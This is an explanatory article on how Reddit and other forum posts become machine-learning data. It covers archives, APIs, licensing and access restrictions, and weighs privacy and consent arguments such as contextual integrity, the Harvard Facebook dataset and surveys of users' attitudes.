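# Collecting public forum posts for machine-learning research: privacy, consent and access barriers

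## How forum posts become machine-learning data

An online forum is a website, or part of one, where people post messages and reply in threads sorted by topic. Forums hold decades of ordinary written conversation, from advice on car repairs to accounts of illness and divorce. Researchers and companies copy these posts in bulk to build machine-learning systems, programs that learn patterns from examples. The ethical debate about forum data starts from the mismatch between this use and the intentions of the people who wrote the posts, who were mostly addressing other forum members.

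Much of the research draws on Reddit, a site founded in 2005 and divided into topical communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Reddit had 3.5 million subreddits in May 2022, according to *Passive data collection on Reddit* (Rocha-Silva, Nogueira and Rodrigues, 2023). It had 130 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026).

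### Who can read a forum

A forum can contain areas that differ in who can read them. Anyone can read an open area without an account, and most discussion on Reddit has taken place in such areas. An area is members-only if people must register to read it, even if registration takes a minute and is open to everyone. People can read a private area, such as a private subreddit or direct messages, only if someone has admitted or invited them.

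An open forum area can become members-only after people have posted in it. Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit would test a logged-in-only mode from the fourth quarter of 2026. Wherever Reddit applies that mode, open subreddits become members-only, including their old posts.

Most people on Reddit write under a pseudonym that stays attached to everything they post from the account. It hides their legal name, but anyone can click on it and read what the account has posted before. Some users therefore open a throwaway account, which they use for one post or a short period and keep separate from their main account. Rocha-Silva and colleagues note that registration asks for little more than an email address, so this is easy to do. A throwaway account usually means that the author tried to keep the post from being linked to them.

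### Four routes from a post to a model

In an invented example, a woman who has panic attacks at work opens a throwaway account and describes them in r/Anxiety, an open subreddit for people with anxiety disorders and those close to them. Her post can reach a machine-learning model in at least four ways.

The official way for researchers to collect posts is through a platform's API (application programming interface), which gives programs access to data under the platform's rules and limits. For example, a researcher's program can request recent posts in r/Anxiety, and Reddit's servers return each one as a structured record with the title, text, account name, time of posting and score from other users' votes. In 2020, one request to Reddit's API returned at most 100 items, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). From July 2023, a program that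 identified itself through Reddit's login system could send 100 free requests a minute, and any other program could send ten. At 100 items a request and 100 requests a minute, downloading the 5.6 billion comments that Reddit users had posted by April 2019 would take about thirteen months without interruption.

An archive removes that wait. Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner founded in 2015, copied Reddit posts as they appeared, stored them in a database and released them as monthly files. A researcher who downloads one month's file gets the woman's post along with nearly everything else posted in open subreddits that month. By April 2019 the archive held 651 million submissions (the posts that open a thread) and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million subreddits. Pushshift also offered its own API, which returned five times as many items per request as Reddit's and allowed full-text searches.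 If the woman deletes her post the next day, the archived copy can remain. Pushshift accepted removal requests, but an author has to know the archive exists before she can send one.

Scraping means copying content from web pages by program, and the program that finds and visits the pages is a crawler. It loads the r/Anxiety page much as a browser does, picks the woman's text out of the surrounding menus and moves on to the next link. A site can leave instructions for crawlers in a text file, robots.txt, but obeying them is voluntary. Scraping and the API can yield the same material. *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of how subreddits regulate AI-generated content, scraped the rules and descriptions of 337,399 subreddits in July 2023. After Reddit changed its rate limits, the study used the API for its 2024 collection and verified that the two methods returned identical data, though they differed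 in speed and in the permissions involved.

The last route is a paid licence, under which a company signs a contract with the platform and receives the posts. The woman takes no part in the negotiation, because she accepted the terms of service, the platform's contract with its users, when she opened her account. Under the user agreement that Reddit put into force for most countries in September 2024, users keep whatever ownership rights they have in their posts but grant Reddit a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use the posts and pass them on, explicitly including for training AI models. Reddit's policy of May 2024 forbids licensees to use posts that their authors have deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). A company that pays may therefore have a clearer written duty to the woman over deleted posts than a student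 who downloaded an old archive.

The technical steps are similar however developers obtain the text. They strip out formatting, duplicates and spam, and cut the text into short units that a model can process. During training, the model makes a prediction about each piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

### What researchers build from posts

The largest collections are used for pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, contains Reddit posts and comments from Pushshift alongside web pages, books and scientific papers. One post among hundreds of millions has little effect on the model, but developers want forum posts in bulk because they contain questions, answers, jokes and quarrels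 in a form that edited prose lacks.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples to teach a model a particular task. Reddit users often end a long post with a one-line summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Researchers gathered such posts and their summaries into a dataset, and in 2020 OpenAI used a filtered version of it to train models to summarise. The Reddit users had unknowingly supplied both the texts to summarise and the example summaries.

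A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as abusive and harmless, or signs of depression and no signs. The posts collected to train classifiers often cover more sensitive subjects, and the collections are narrower. *'Scraping' Reddit posts for academic research?* (Adams, 2024) describes the Reddit Mental Health Dataset, which Low and colleagues built through Pushshift to follow mental health during the Covid-19 pandemic. They took posts from fifteen communities for specific conditions, including r/SuicideWatch, r/schizophrenia and r/EDAnonymous (for eating disorders), and from comparison groups such as r/jokes and r/personalfinance. The name of a subreddit can serve as a label in such data, so that a post in r/depression is treated as an example of how people with depression write. The team used supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, along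 with other language analysis. They found that posts in the clusters on suicidality and loneliness more than doubled early in the pandemic. They then released the dataset publicly, with posts from 826,961 users.

Health services could benefit by learning of a rise in distress while it was happening. But Low and colleagues also wrote that their analysis "identified at-risk users", and a tool that can do that for a whole population can also be used on one person. Classifiers also make mistakes. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) uses labels from a language model that sorted comments about moderators by sentiment and was right on 72.4 per cent of test cases. That error rate may be tolerable in an average over thousands of comments, but a classifier that is wrong so often would be a poor basis for judging somebody's mental health.

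The number of academic papers using Reddit data grew from two in 2010 to 230 in 2019, and the total reached 727 by the end of April 2020. That is a minimum, because the count excludes theses and covers only works in English with "Reddit" in the title, abstract or keywords. Fifty-seven per cent of lead authors came from departments of computer science, mathematics and engineering. Papers named r/politics most often, with 36 mentioning it, but 26 named r/depression and 20 named r/SuicideWatch. Researchers reported using Reddit's own API in 149 cases and Pushshift in 92, while 217 papers gave no explicit account of how the data were obtained. The count ends in the first months of the pandemic, when, as Adams describes, scholars who could no longer meet participants in person turned increasingly to forum posts.

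### How access to Reddit narrowed

For years Reddit was unusual among large platforms in staying open to data collection. Facebook had sharply restricted its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy used personal data that an academic had collected through an app. The restrictions left researchers with no way to collect data systematically that complied with Facebook's terms, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) recounts. From 2023 Twitter charged between $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million.

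Reddit followed in April 2023, when it announced new API rules to stop other companies from using its data to train AI, according to *Reddit Rehab* (2025). From 1 July it charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests above the free limits. This price was modest for a small research project but ruinous for Apollo, a popular independent app for reading Reddit on phones. Reddit also cut off Pushshift's access that spring and later restored it for moderators only.

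Licensing deals came next. Early in 2024, Google agreed to pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit content, according to Reuters and 404 Media. Reddit wrote in its stock-market filing that it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base". OpenAI and others also licensed Reddit's content, Fortune (2025) noted in its coverage of Reddit's lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic. The licensing business has not grown as investors hoped. Reddit's shares fell 21 per cent in the summer of 2026 after it announced no new data deals, The Straits Times reported, and advertising remains its main source of revenue.

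Reddit restricted access further in autumn 2026. According to the timetable Tsai (2026) compiled from Reddit's announcements in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, the company stopped taking new API requests on 31 October and set 13 November as the end of its RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts. It will begin cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end public API access in March. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the change to logged-in reading would improve the user experience, strengthen the advertising business and protect against scraping bots. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found only two of these reasons believable.

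Researchers can still get Reddit data. Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift, publishes new files every month, and *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* uses archive data up to April 2026. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes Reddit for Research, an official programme for non-commercial academic work that Reddit is building with OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation. Reddit decides which academics get access through the programme.

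### Who controls what

Forum users can usually edit or delete their posts on the forum, and they usually keep the copyright, but neither reliably gives them control over copies that other people have saved.

Volunteer moderators run individual subreddits. They write the local rules and remove posts, and some forbid data collection without their consent, as Rocha-Silva and colleagues point out. But under the 2024 user agreement, Reddit may overturn any moderator's decision, and moderators may not sign agreements on behalf of their subreddits without the company's written approval. Reddit can therefore license a subreddit's posts to a paying company even if its moderators require researchers to ask permission.

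The platform controls the servers, the API, the login page and the terms of service. Reddit's agreement permits crawling within the limits of robots.txt and forbids scraping without prior written consent. Researchers decide what to collect, how long to keep it, whether to quote it and whether to release it. An ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), can demand changes to a study or refuse to approve it, but only if the study counts as research on people. *Emotions, Context, and Substance Use in Adolescents* (2025) analyses posts about drugs and alcohol from r/teenagers, and states that neither board approval nor consent was necessary because the data were public and the researchers had no contact with the users.

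These parties can want incompatible things, as they did in June 2023. Reddit wanted payment for its data, but many moderators relied on outside apps that the new fees threatened. On 12 June almost 7,000 subreddits, including r/science and r/funny, went private in protest, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), whose own experiment was running on Reddit at the time. In the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor objected to companies building for-profit models on scraped data but wanted free access for researchers, students and the makers of moderation tools. The people who wrote the posts had no formal say. Someone who had written in r/science for years found that a moderator had made those posts private overnight, while the archives still held copies.

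The woman who posted in r/Anxiety is in the same position. Does she have any claim to privacy over a post that anyone could read when she wrote it? Does a researcher need her consent to train a classifier on it? If Reddit now restricts access to the post with a login or a rate limit, may the researcher ever bypass that barrier without permission?

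## Can people expect privacy for what they post openly?

Because the woman who posted in r/Anxiety chose an open subreddit, she has little ground to complain that a stranger read her post. Many researchers would say she gave up any claim to privacy, but that argument is much weaker if someone copied the post, combined it with others she had written and used it for a purpose she had no reason to expect.

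### The argument that the data is already public

In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The author chose to post in an open area, when she could have told fewer people in a private one.
2. She knew, or could easily have found out, that strangers can read an open post and keep a copy.
3. A person's privacy suffers only when someone obtains what that person has kept back from them.
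4. A researcher who copies an open post obtains only what every other reader already had.

By this argument, copying her post does not invade her privacy, but that doesn't mean researchers may do whatever they like with it. Publishing her username next to a diagnosis could lead to her losing a job. Someone who accepts the argument can still condemn that as a harm, though they would deny that it breached her privacy.

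The premises are hard to dismiss. In 2013 an advisory committee to HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, pointed out that an online archive is itself a recording. It asked whether anyone could reasonably expect not to be recorded unless the site explicitly said it kept no record. The fourth premise relies on a comparison with a public square, where a sociologist may take notes on passers-by without asking each of them. Chapman University (2024) uses this analogy to place studies of open posts outside ethics review. Rejecting the argument altogether would also hinder research, because if openly published words stayed private, researchers would need permission to study a politician's posts or an extremist group's recruiting messages.

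### What people predict and what they are entitled to

In this debate, "expectation" can mean a prediction about what others will do or a belief about what they owe us. A lodger who knows that her landlord opens letters predicts that he will open hers, but she is still entitled to have him leave them alone. Conversely, a man on a crowded train may assume that nobody is listening to his phone call, yet have no complaint against a passenger who overhears it.

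Surveys of forum users mostly record what users predict and prefer, which is evidence about the privacy they are entitled to but cannot settle the question. The HHS committee observed that a person may assume "perhaps in ignorance" that a post is private, and that this assumption is not always reasonable. But it still considered the mistake relevant, because someone who wrongly believed that only a small group would see an embarrassing post might otherwise never have written it. The committee thought that the duty to avoid harming people could justify more caution here than the regulations require. *Ethical challenges in online research* (Sugiura, Pope and Wiles, 2016), a case study of forums and online medicine purchasing, goes further and calls for new guidelines to take account of what participants regard as public or private.

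When a platform announces a practice, it changes what users predict, but it doesn't automatically change what they are entitled to. If it did, a landlord could gain the right to open tenants' letters by putting up a notice in the hall.

### How US research rules classify an open post

The Common Rule, the main set of US federal regulations on research involving people, defines private information by what a person can *reasonably* expect, not merely what they predict. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it includes information about behaviour in a setting where "an individual can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also includes information, such as a medical record, that someone provided for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public".

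This definition helps decide whether an ethics board has to review a study at all. The National Cancer Institute's *Human Subjects Considerations for Social Media Research* (2019) explains how. Suppose a team wants to download r/Anxiety. Because the team will not contact the users or intervene in their lives, the project counts as human subjects research only if it uses information that is both identifiable and private. Anyone on the internet can read the subreddit without permission from the users or Reddit, so the posts are public, and it doesn't matter whether the team could work out who wrote them. The institute treats a study of YouTube videos the same way, even though viewers may be able to identify the people who posted them. The team can write "not human subjects research" on its grant application, with a justification, and the regulations do not require it to ask for consent.

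This result is less certain than it seems, because both the National Cancer Institute and the HHS committee make an exception where the law or a site's terms indicate that information is private. Both also ask researchers to consider the norms a community has expressed. A board could read Reddit's ban on scraping without written consent as such an indication, although restricting who may copy a post is not the same as promising that it is private.

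The regulations also cover a researcher who "generates" identifiable private information. A classifier might infer depression from what someone posts openly about sleep and food, producing a guess about her health that she never published. It is unclear whether a board should call that guess private information, because the definition refers to the setting in which people behave and the purpose for which they provide information, and an inference fits neither well.

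Classifying a study as human subjects research determines whether it needs review, but doesn't settle whether it is ethical. The University of Pennsylvania IRB's *Social Behavioral Research* states that work on publicly available data is not human subjects research, but that ethical considerations still apply.

### The Harvard Facebook dataset

The best-known dispute over the "already public" argument concerns a class of Harvard students. In 2006 sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, started to download the Facebook profiles of the university's first-year students. They had permission from Facebook and Harvard, but did not ask the students. According to Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, research assistants looked up all 1,640 students and saved the 1,446 profiles they could view. The team planned to repeat this every year until the students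 graduated, and added the university's housing records to the data. In September 2008 it released the first year's data without names and described the source only as an anonymous university in the north-eastern United States.

Zimmer worked out within days that the university was Harvard, without opening the dataset. A freely available codebook describing the variables listed a combination of degree subjects that only Harvard offered. The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, had also described Harvard's unusual housing system in a recorded talk. Zimmer did not try to identify any student, but the codebook showed that five states, including Montana and Wyoming, had only one student each in the data. Anyone who identified one of these students could have looked up the political views and sexual interests in that student's record. The team suspended access in early October, and the data was still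 offline a year later.

Kaufman defended the project by comparing it to taking notes in a public square. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, can watch only a few people at once and learns only what is visible. The Harvard team worked from a list of names and set out to collect data on an entire class for four years, including students' friendships, politics and home states.

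He also showed that some of the profiles may never have been public. Facebook let students restrict their profiles to members of their university's network. The assistants belonged to that network, so they could see pages closed to outsiders, and the team then released the data outside it. The codebook included a warning that a profile was "public" or "private" only from the point of view of the assistant who downloaded it. This is the most damaging point against the Harvard project, but it applies more to members-only and private areas of a forum than to r/Anxiety, which had no such restriction when the woman posted.

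Another of Zimmer's objections does apply to her. He argues that taking personal information out of the setting people intended it for and amassing it in a database is an affront to their dignity, even if no harm follows. Kaufman had asked what hackers would want with the students' information, as if privacy were only a matter of preventing harm. It is hard, though, to say which uses fall outside the intended setting. A senator who posts a speech means it for everyone, including critics and researchers, while a patient who asks other patients about side effects probably doesn't expect the question to go beyond them.

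### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory that tries to draw this line. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) described what she called the problem of privacy in public, which is that people resent the routine recording and analysis of what they do in the open. Her answer, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), was that privacy also covers information people have disclosed. People constantly disclose things under unwritten rules about where the information may go next. *Privacy*, a section of the digital research textbook Bit by Bit, gives the example of patients who would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. On this view, privacy is "a right to appropriate flow of personal information".

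Nissenbaum (2013) describes an information flow by five parameters: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient, and the conditions under which it is passed on. For the post about panic attacks, these parameters change as follows.

| Parameter | When she posts in r/Anxiety | When the post enters a public training set |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | An archive or researcher holding a copy |
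| Subject | The woman and anyone she mentions | The same people |
| Recipient | Members and others who come across the thread | Developers and anyone else who downloads the dataset |
| Type of information | An account of her symptoms, with a request for advice | The same text, perhaps with the label "anxiety" |
| Conditions of flow | Readers can answer her, and she can delete the post | Copies may last indefinitely, and nobody tells her that they exist |

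*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, explains that the theory then prescribes two steps. The researcher first compares the new flow with the norms of the setting or, if the setting is too new to have any, with those of the most similar older setting. A support group in a church hall is a plausible model for r/Anxiety. Anyone may walk in and listen, but the people there would not expect a visitor to record them all and hand out copies. A training set passes posts to new recipients under new conditions that those norms would not allow, so the flow is suspect.

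A suspect flow may still be acceptable. In the second step, the researcher asks whether it serves general moral and political values and the purposes of the setting. People use r/Anxiety to get and give help. A study that tracks distress in order to improve health services advances that purpose, and could do so without releasing the posts to anyone else. A tool that helps employers screen out anxious applicants would work against it, and people who heard of the tool might stop asking for help. General pretraining is harder to judge, because it does little for the forum but also makes little use of any one person's story. Under this theory, one dataset can be acceptable and another unacceptable even if both contain the same open post, whereas the "already public" argument gives no privacy reason to treat them differently.

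### Obscurity and aggregation

Information that is open in principle can be hard to find in practice, and this practical obscurity protects people. The woman's post soon drops down the page, and few readers will scroll back to it. If a researcher adds it to an archive with full-text search, it loses that protection. Some forums build obscurity into their design. In the "chat" section of Mumsnet Talk, the forum of a British parenting website, threads disappeared after 90 days. Mackenzie (2016), in *Identifying informational norms in Mumsnet Talk*, recognised that saving and reproducing these threads would make them available to a different audience for much longer.

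The HHS committee took the opposite view of official documents. Tax assessments and marriage licences once sat in courthouses and are now searchable online, but the committee held that easier access had not changed their public nature. The comparison with forum posts is imperfect because officials keep such records open for people who need to rely on them, for instance when buying a house, whereas nobody needs to rely on the woman's account of her panic attacks. The Living Library summarises a survey about public records in which researchers varied who received the data and where it came from, because they expected such details to affect people's judgments of "public" information.

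The obscurity of a post is a better reason not to make it easier to find than not to read it. A team that publishes a searchable copy of r/Anxiety makes the woman easier to find, whereas a team that only analyses the posts on its own server does not.

Aggregation, or combining scattered information, can reveal things that no single post did. Suppose the woman had used her main account, where she had also mentioned her town in one subreddit, her job in another and her children's ages in a third. A reader of any one thread would learn little, but someone who sorted an archive by account name might end up with a description that fits only her and includes her anxiety. The HHS committee acknowledged this problem and left ethics boards to judge when details that don't identify anyone on their own do so in combination.

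Very few strangers have the patience to compile a profile from someone's public posts, but language models can now do much of the work for those who don't. This weakens one possible defence of open collection, that a profile made of public facts is itself public because a patient stranger could have compiled it. The privacy objection to combining posts is strongest against datasets that group them by author, as many mental-health collections do. It is weaker against a pretraining corpus without account names, although a single long post can contain enough detail to identify its author.

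Aggregation is also a problem for contextual integrity, whose norms apply to recognisable types of information, such as a diagnosis. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) raises the problem that raw data such as bare GPS coordinates seem meaningless and so escape the norms, even though someone may later derive sensitive information from them.

### Warnings, unclear norms and custom

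Defenders of open collection can argue that users had fair warning. Mumsnet labelled its forum "public", and Reddit's 2024 agreement explicitly mentions AI training. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that notice and consent is basically flawed because it assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who joined Reddit in 2012 could hardly have foreseen what companies would build from her posts a decade later. Someone who read a clear warning in 2025 and posted anyway has a weaker complaint, at least if she could have found the same help elsewhere.

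A more serious reply is that nobody can say with confidence what the norms are. Diamantis argues that they depend on how one describes the setting. Supporters of contextual integrity compare a search engine to a public library and its users to researchers, while Google would probably describe the same people as consumers of its services. Similarly, r/Anxiety could be a support group, the letters page of a newspaper or a public square, and each comparison favours a different verdict. The theory's second step is also uncertain, because the theory does not rank values such as freedom, security and efficiency. Diamantis is mainly worried about courts, where a rich company can pay for the best case for a convenient comparison. Researchers planning a dataset may also be tempted to choose the comparison that suits them, and often nobody is there to argue against it.

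The rival approach is also vague, though less so. The HHS committee noted that the Common Rule calls information identifiable when a researcher can "readily" ascertain the person's identity, but neither the regulations nor official guidance defined the phrase. Diamantis offers no alternative theory and concedes that all the others may be worse.

The third reply is that the theory favours whatever is customary. Nissenbaum put this objection on one of her own slides: "This is a terribly conservative theory!" If appropriate flows are simply the usual ones, any practice becomes appropriate once it has gone on long enough. Archives have copied Reddit since 2015, and a company could say that copying is now part of how forums work. Diamantis expects this to happen in court, where a practice that survives one challenge would gradually become part of the baseline for judging the next.

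Nissenbaum's theory partly guards against this, because custom creates only a presumption, which the second step can overturn. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) also insists that "context" should mean a social domain, not a technical platform or business model. On that reading, the norms for r/Anxiety come from the way people treat confidences about illness, and Reddit cannot rewrite them by selling licences. This works well for illness forums, which can draw on a long tradition of discretion. It is less helpful for a forum for video game memes, which has no obvious older counterpart.

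### How a researcher can find out a forum's norms

Mackenzie, a linguist, points out that Nissenbaum gave little advice on identifying norms and relied on what she called "an intuitive sense". Mackenzie tried to be more systematic when studying how people write about motherhood on Mumsnet Talk. Anyone could read its threads, but posting required an account.

She observed the forum regularly for five months in 2014 and wrote memos about what she saw and about her own assumptions. She tried to read as a participant would, asking how she would feel if her complaints about her husband or child appeared in print without her knowledge. She also consulted Mumsnet's staff and exchanged private messages with users. Finally, she picked two threads from a set of fifty and analysed their language for signs of whom the writers were addressing.

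Mumsnet users appeared to be writing for one another. They used abbreviations such as "DD" for "darling daughter" and replied to one another by name, and newcomers to some long threads asked permission to join. Users valued anonymity highly, and some often changed their usernames or altered details of their lives, such as a child's sex. They also feared that outsiders, including journalists, would misunderstand them. One user, BertieBotts, knew that strangers could read her posts but objected to a particular way of using them. She compared the forum to a pub, where anyone may join a conversation or stand close enough to hear it, but she thought that somebody hiding in the corner and taking notes "feels like eavesdropping".

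Mackenzie at first believed that open posts needed no consent, but she later wrote to everyone whose words she wanted to quote or analyse in detail, and she left out those who refused or did not answer. The replies differed even within a single thread. Some people thanked her and said they had assumed their words were open to all, while others seemed offended that she had asked. She concluded that norms are patterns of expectation, not fixed rules, and that Nissenbaum had underestimated how much individuals vary.

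Her evidence about users' reasons comes largely from a few people who were willing to write back at length, on a forum whose members were mostly mothers with above-average incomes. No one could correspond with all 826,961 users in the Reddit Mental Health Dataset, but a team building a large dataset could still use much of her method. It could read each forum for some weeks before collecting anything, ask the moderators what members would object to, and describe the plan to a small sample of users. If a third of the sample objected, the team would have good reason to think many other users would too, though it would not know which ones.

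### What the features of a forum show

Without a study of that kind, a researcher has to rely on features visible from outside. **Audience size** affects how likely strangers are to see a post, but it is a weaker guide to whom the author was addressing. On Mumsnet Talk, Mackenzie found small groups holding their own conversations within a busy open forum. A small readership does not prove that a post was confidential either, since many people write for the general public and reach only a few readers.

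The topic of a post is a better guide to how much harm exposure could do than to how much privacy its writer expects. Posts about illness, sex or crime can seriously harm the people who wrote them. But a patient campaigning for better treatment may describe her symptoms to reach as many strangers as possible, and a seemingly harmless thread about schools can reveal where a family lives.

Universities disagree about whether posts behind a login are public. Under the University of Maine's *Using Social Media for Research Purposes*, posts are public only if people can read them without an account. Indiana University accepts that data behind a login may be publicly available, as long as anyone can create an account. The University of New England's *Distinguishing Public vs. Private Online Groups for Research Recruitment* (2025) has an intermediate "semi-public" category. A login page sets a boundary,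 but if anyone can register in a minute, members have little reason to think they know who is reading their posts. The timing of the login requirement also matters. If Reddit puts r/Anxiety behind a login in 2027, that won't show what people expected when they posted there in 2020.

**Stated rules** are the most direct evidence, especially when they mention research. *Hazy Boundaries* (Kantanen and Manninen, 2016) studied a LinkedIn group for people in higher education whose written policy called it "quasi-public" for academic research. But the group published that policy after the project had started, and the discussion analysed dated from 2010, so its participants could not have relied on the policy. Rules also show what the people in charge think, and members may never have read them. If the rules do not mention research, the HHS committee suggested following the site's privacy policy,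 and considering the site public if it has none. That is a workable default for deciding whether a study needs review, but it is poor evidence that the members would agree.

Pseudonymity is evidence for both sides. People who hide their names have usually realised that strangers may read their posts, which weakens any claim that they thought they were alone. But the woman's throwaway account suggests that she accepted strangers as readers but did not want them to know who she was.

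## What users say and do about research on their posts

When a forum's design leaves its members' expectations unclear, researchers can ask the members or observe how they react to being studied. Most people want researchers to ask before using their posts, and many of them would agree if asked. Opinions otherwise vary widely depending on how the posts would be used, and even more from person to person.

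### Wanting to be asked

In July 2016, two researchers surveyed Twitter users about academic studies of tweets. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers small sums for short tasks, and received 368 valid responses. Their main analysis covers the 268 people who mostly used public accounts, which anyone can read. The other 100, who mostly used protected accounts that only approved followers can read, viewed research less favourably throughout.

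Of the 268 respondents, 61.2 per cent had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 64.9 per cent thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. However, 53.4 per cent would let a university researcher use one of their tweets if the researcher asked, 13.8 per cent would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. If they could opt out of all academic research, 29.1 per cent would do so and 46.3 per cent would not.

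These answers are compatible, because people may be glad to let researchers use their posts if asked and still be annoyed to find them used without permission. A researcher who doesn't ask because most people would agree also takes posts from those who would have refused, about one in seven in this sample.

Many respondents were also mistaken about the rules. Of those surveyed, 42.7 per cent believed that researchers needed a user's permission to use a tweet, and most of this group thought that using one without it would break researchers' ethical rules. US ethics boards usually require no consent for research on public posts, so some people may have tweeted in the mistaken belief that researchers would have to ask them first.

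The wording of the questions made a large difference. The researchers first explained that people are usually not told when a study uses their tweets. When they then asked respondents how they would feel if a study used one of their tweets, 27 per cent were uncomfortable. When they asked about a study that used the tweet without informing them at all, 67 per cent were uncomfortable. Respondents had already learned that this was normal practice, but the second question drew their attention to it. A single figure for how many users object is therefore hard to interpret without the question that was asked.

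### Which uses people mind

The researchers also varied the circumstances one at a time. The percentages below leave out people who were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable.

| How a study might use the tweet | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| A program analyses it and no researcher reads it | 17% | 53% |
| It is one among millions | 21% | 53% |
| The paper quotes it anonymously | 26% | 48% |
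| Researchers read it | 37% | 38% |
| It is one among a few dozen | 47% | 29% |
| The paper quotes it with the username | 56% | 22% |
| The user had deleted it | 64% | 16% |
| It came from a protected account | 75% | 11% |

Pretraining a language model resembles the two cases that respondents found most acceptable, because developers process millions of texts automatically and read very few of them. But a corpus built from an archive can also contain deleted posts, and nobody tells users that their posts are in it. Respondents judged one circumstance at a time, so the figures don't measure how they would judge such a corpus as a whole.

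Users are less comfortable with datasets that group posts by author. When the researchers asked about a study that used someone's entire Twitter history, 48 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable, compared with 27 per cent for a single tweet.

People with a chronic illness made a similar distinction between bulk analysis and individual attention. *The Conceptual and Practical Ethical Dilemmas of Using Health Discussion Board Posts* (Bond, 2013) reports email interviews with 26 contributors to diabetes forums that anyone could read. The interviewees agreed that their posts were in the public domain and that researchers could freely use them in aggregate. Several welcomed this as a way for patients to be heard.

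The interviewees disagreed about being quoted. Some had no objection, while others wanted researchers to ask first. One, who also wrote a blog about diabetes, said it would feel like "theft" if a medical paper quoted the blog without asking. Some wanted credit for their words and others wanted anonymity, so no single policy on quoting could have satisfied everyone. Another interviewee would allow quotation for research but not for commercial gain, a condition that researchers cannot guarantee if they release a dataset openly.

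### How much consent matters to Reddit users

In *When research is the context*, Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak came closer to having users judge a whole project. In September 2020, they showed each of 403 American Reddit users 35 short imaginary scenarios, or vignettes. Every vignette stated who was collecting data, what data, why, and what they would tell the user. One might describe psychology researchers who collect posts from throwaway accounts to assess mental health and get consent beforehand. The next might describe a technology company that collects votes to personalise advertising and never notifies anyone.

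The survey software chose each detail of a scenario at random from a list, which allowed more than 3,000 combinations. Respondents used one slider from 0 to 100 to rate how appropriate they found the use, and another to rate how much it concerned them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one, including consent, shifted the ratings. The method also makes it harder for respondents to give the answer that sounds right, because they rate whole scenarios instead of being asked directly whether consent matters.

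| Detail in the scenario | Average "appropriate" rating | Average "concerning" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Users consent beforehand | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Users get the study details afterwards | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| Users are never notified | 51.2 | 66.9 |
| The purpose is to combat online harassment | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| The purpose is to assess mental health | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| The purpose is to predict sexuality or sexual preferences | 49.4 | 66.7 |
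| The data are votes | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| The data are posts from throwaway accounts | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| The data are a full comment history | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| The data are direct messages | 52.9 | 66.0 |

In the team's statistical model, prior consent raised the appropriateness rating by about 6 points compared with telling users afterwards, and never telling them lowered it by about 5. These estimates differ slightly from the gaps in the table because the model allows for differences between respondents. The effects were smaller among users of Instagram and dating apps, whom the team surveyed separately, with prior consent adding only 2 to 3 points.

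Gilbert and colleagues concluded that consent was the most influential factor on all three platforms. On Reddit, however, the purpose of the research mattered about as much. Average ratings there differed by 13.5 points between the most and least acceptable purposes, and by 11 points between prior consent and never being notified. If these effects add up, Reddit users would find a study that predicted people's sexuality with their prior consent about as acceptable as one that examined harassment without notifying anyone.

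Two other results are relevant to datasets like those built from r/Anxiety. The researchers had expected throwaway posts to be sensitive, but respondents found them more acceptable to use than a full comment history. One likely reason is that a throwaway post isn't linked to the rest of its author's writing. Respondents also rated data collection by psychologists at 60.2, by computer scientists at 56.9 and by advertisers at 55.9. The difference between computer scientists and advertisers was not statistically significant, so machine-learning researchers can't assume that Reddit users will trust them more than a company just because they work at a university.

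### Why the effect of consent looks small

The six-point difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 30 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating for prior consent would be higher than a randomly chosen rating for later disclosure only about 55 times in 100.

Much of this spread comes from differences between people, since some respondents found nearly everything acceptable and others almost nothing. Individual respondents' average ratings had a standard deviation of 24 points, which is a little over half of the total variation. The other details in each scenario added to the spread, because consent may do little to make a scenario acceptable when the police are collecting direct messages.

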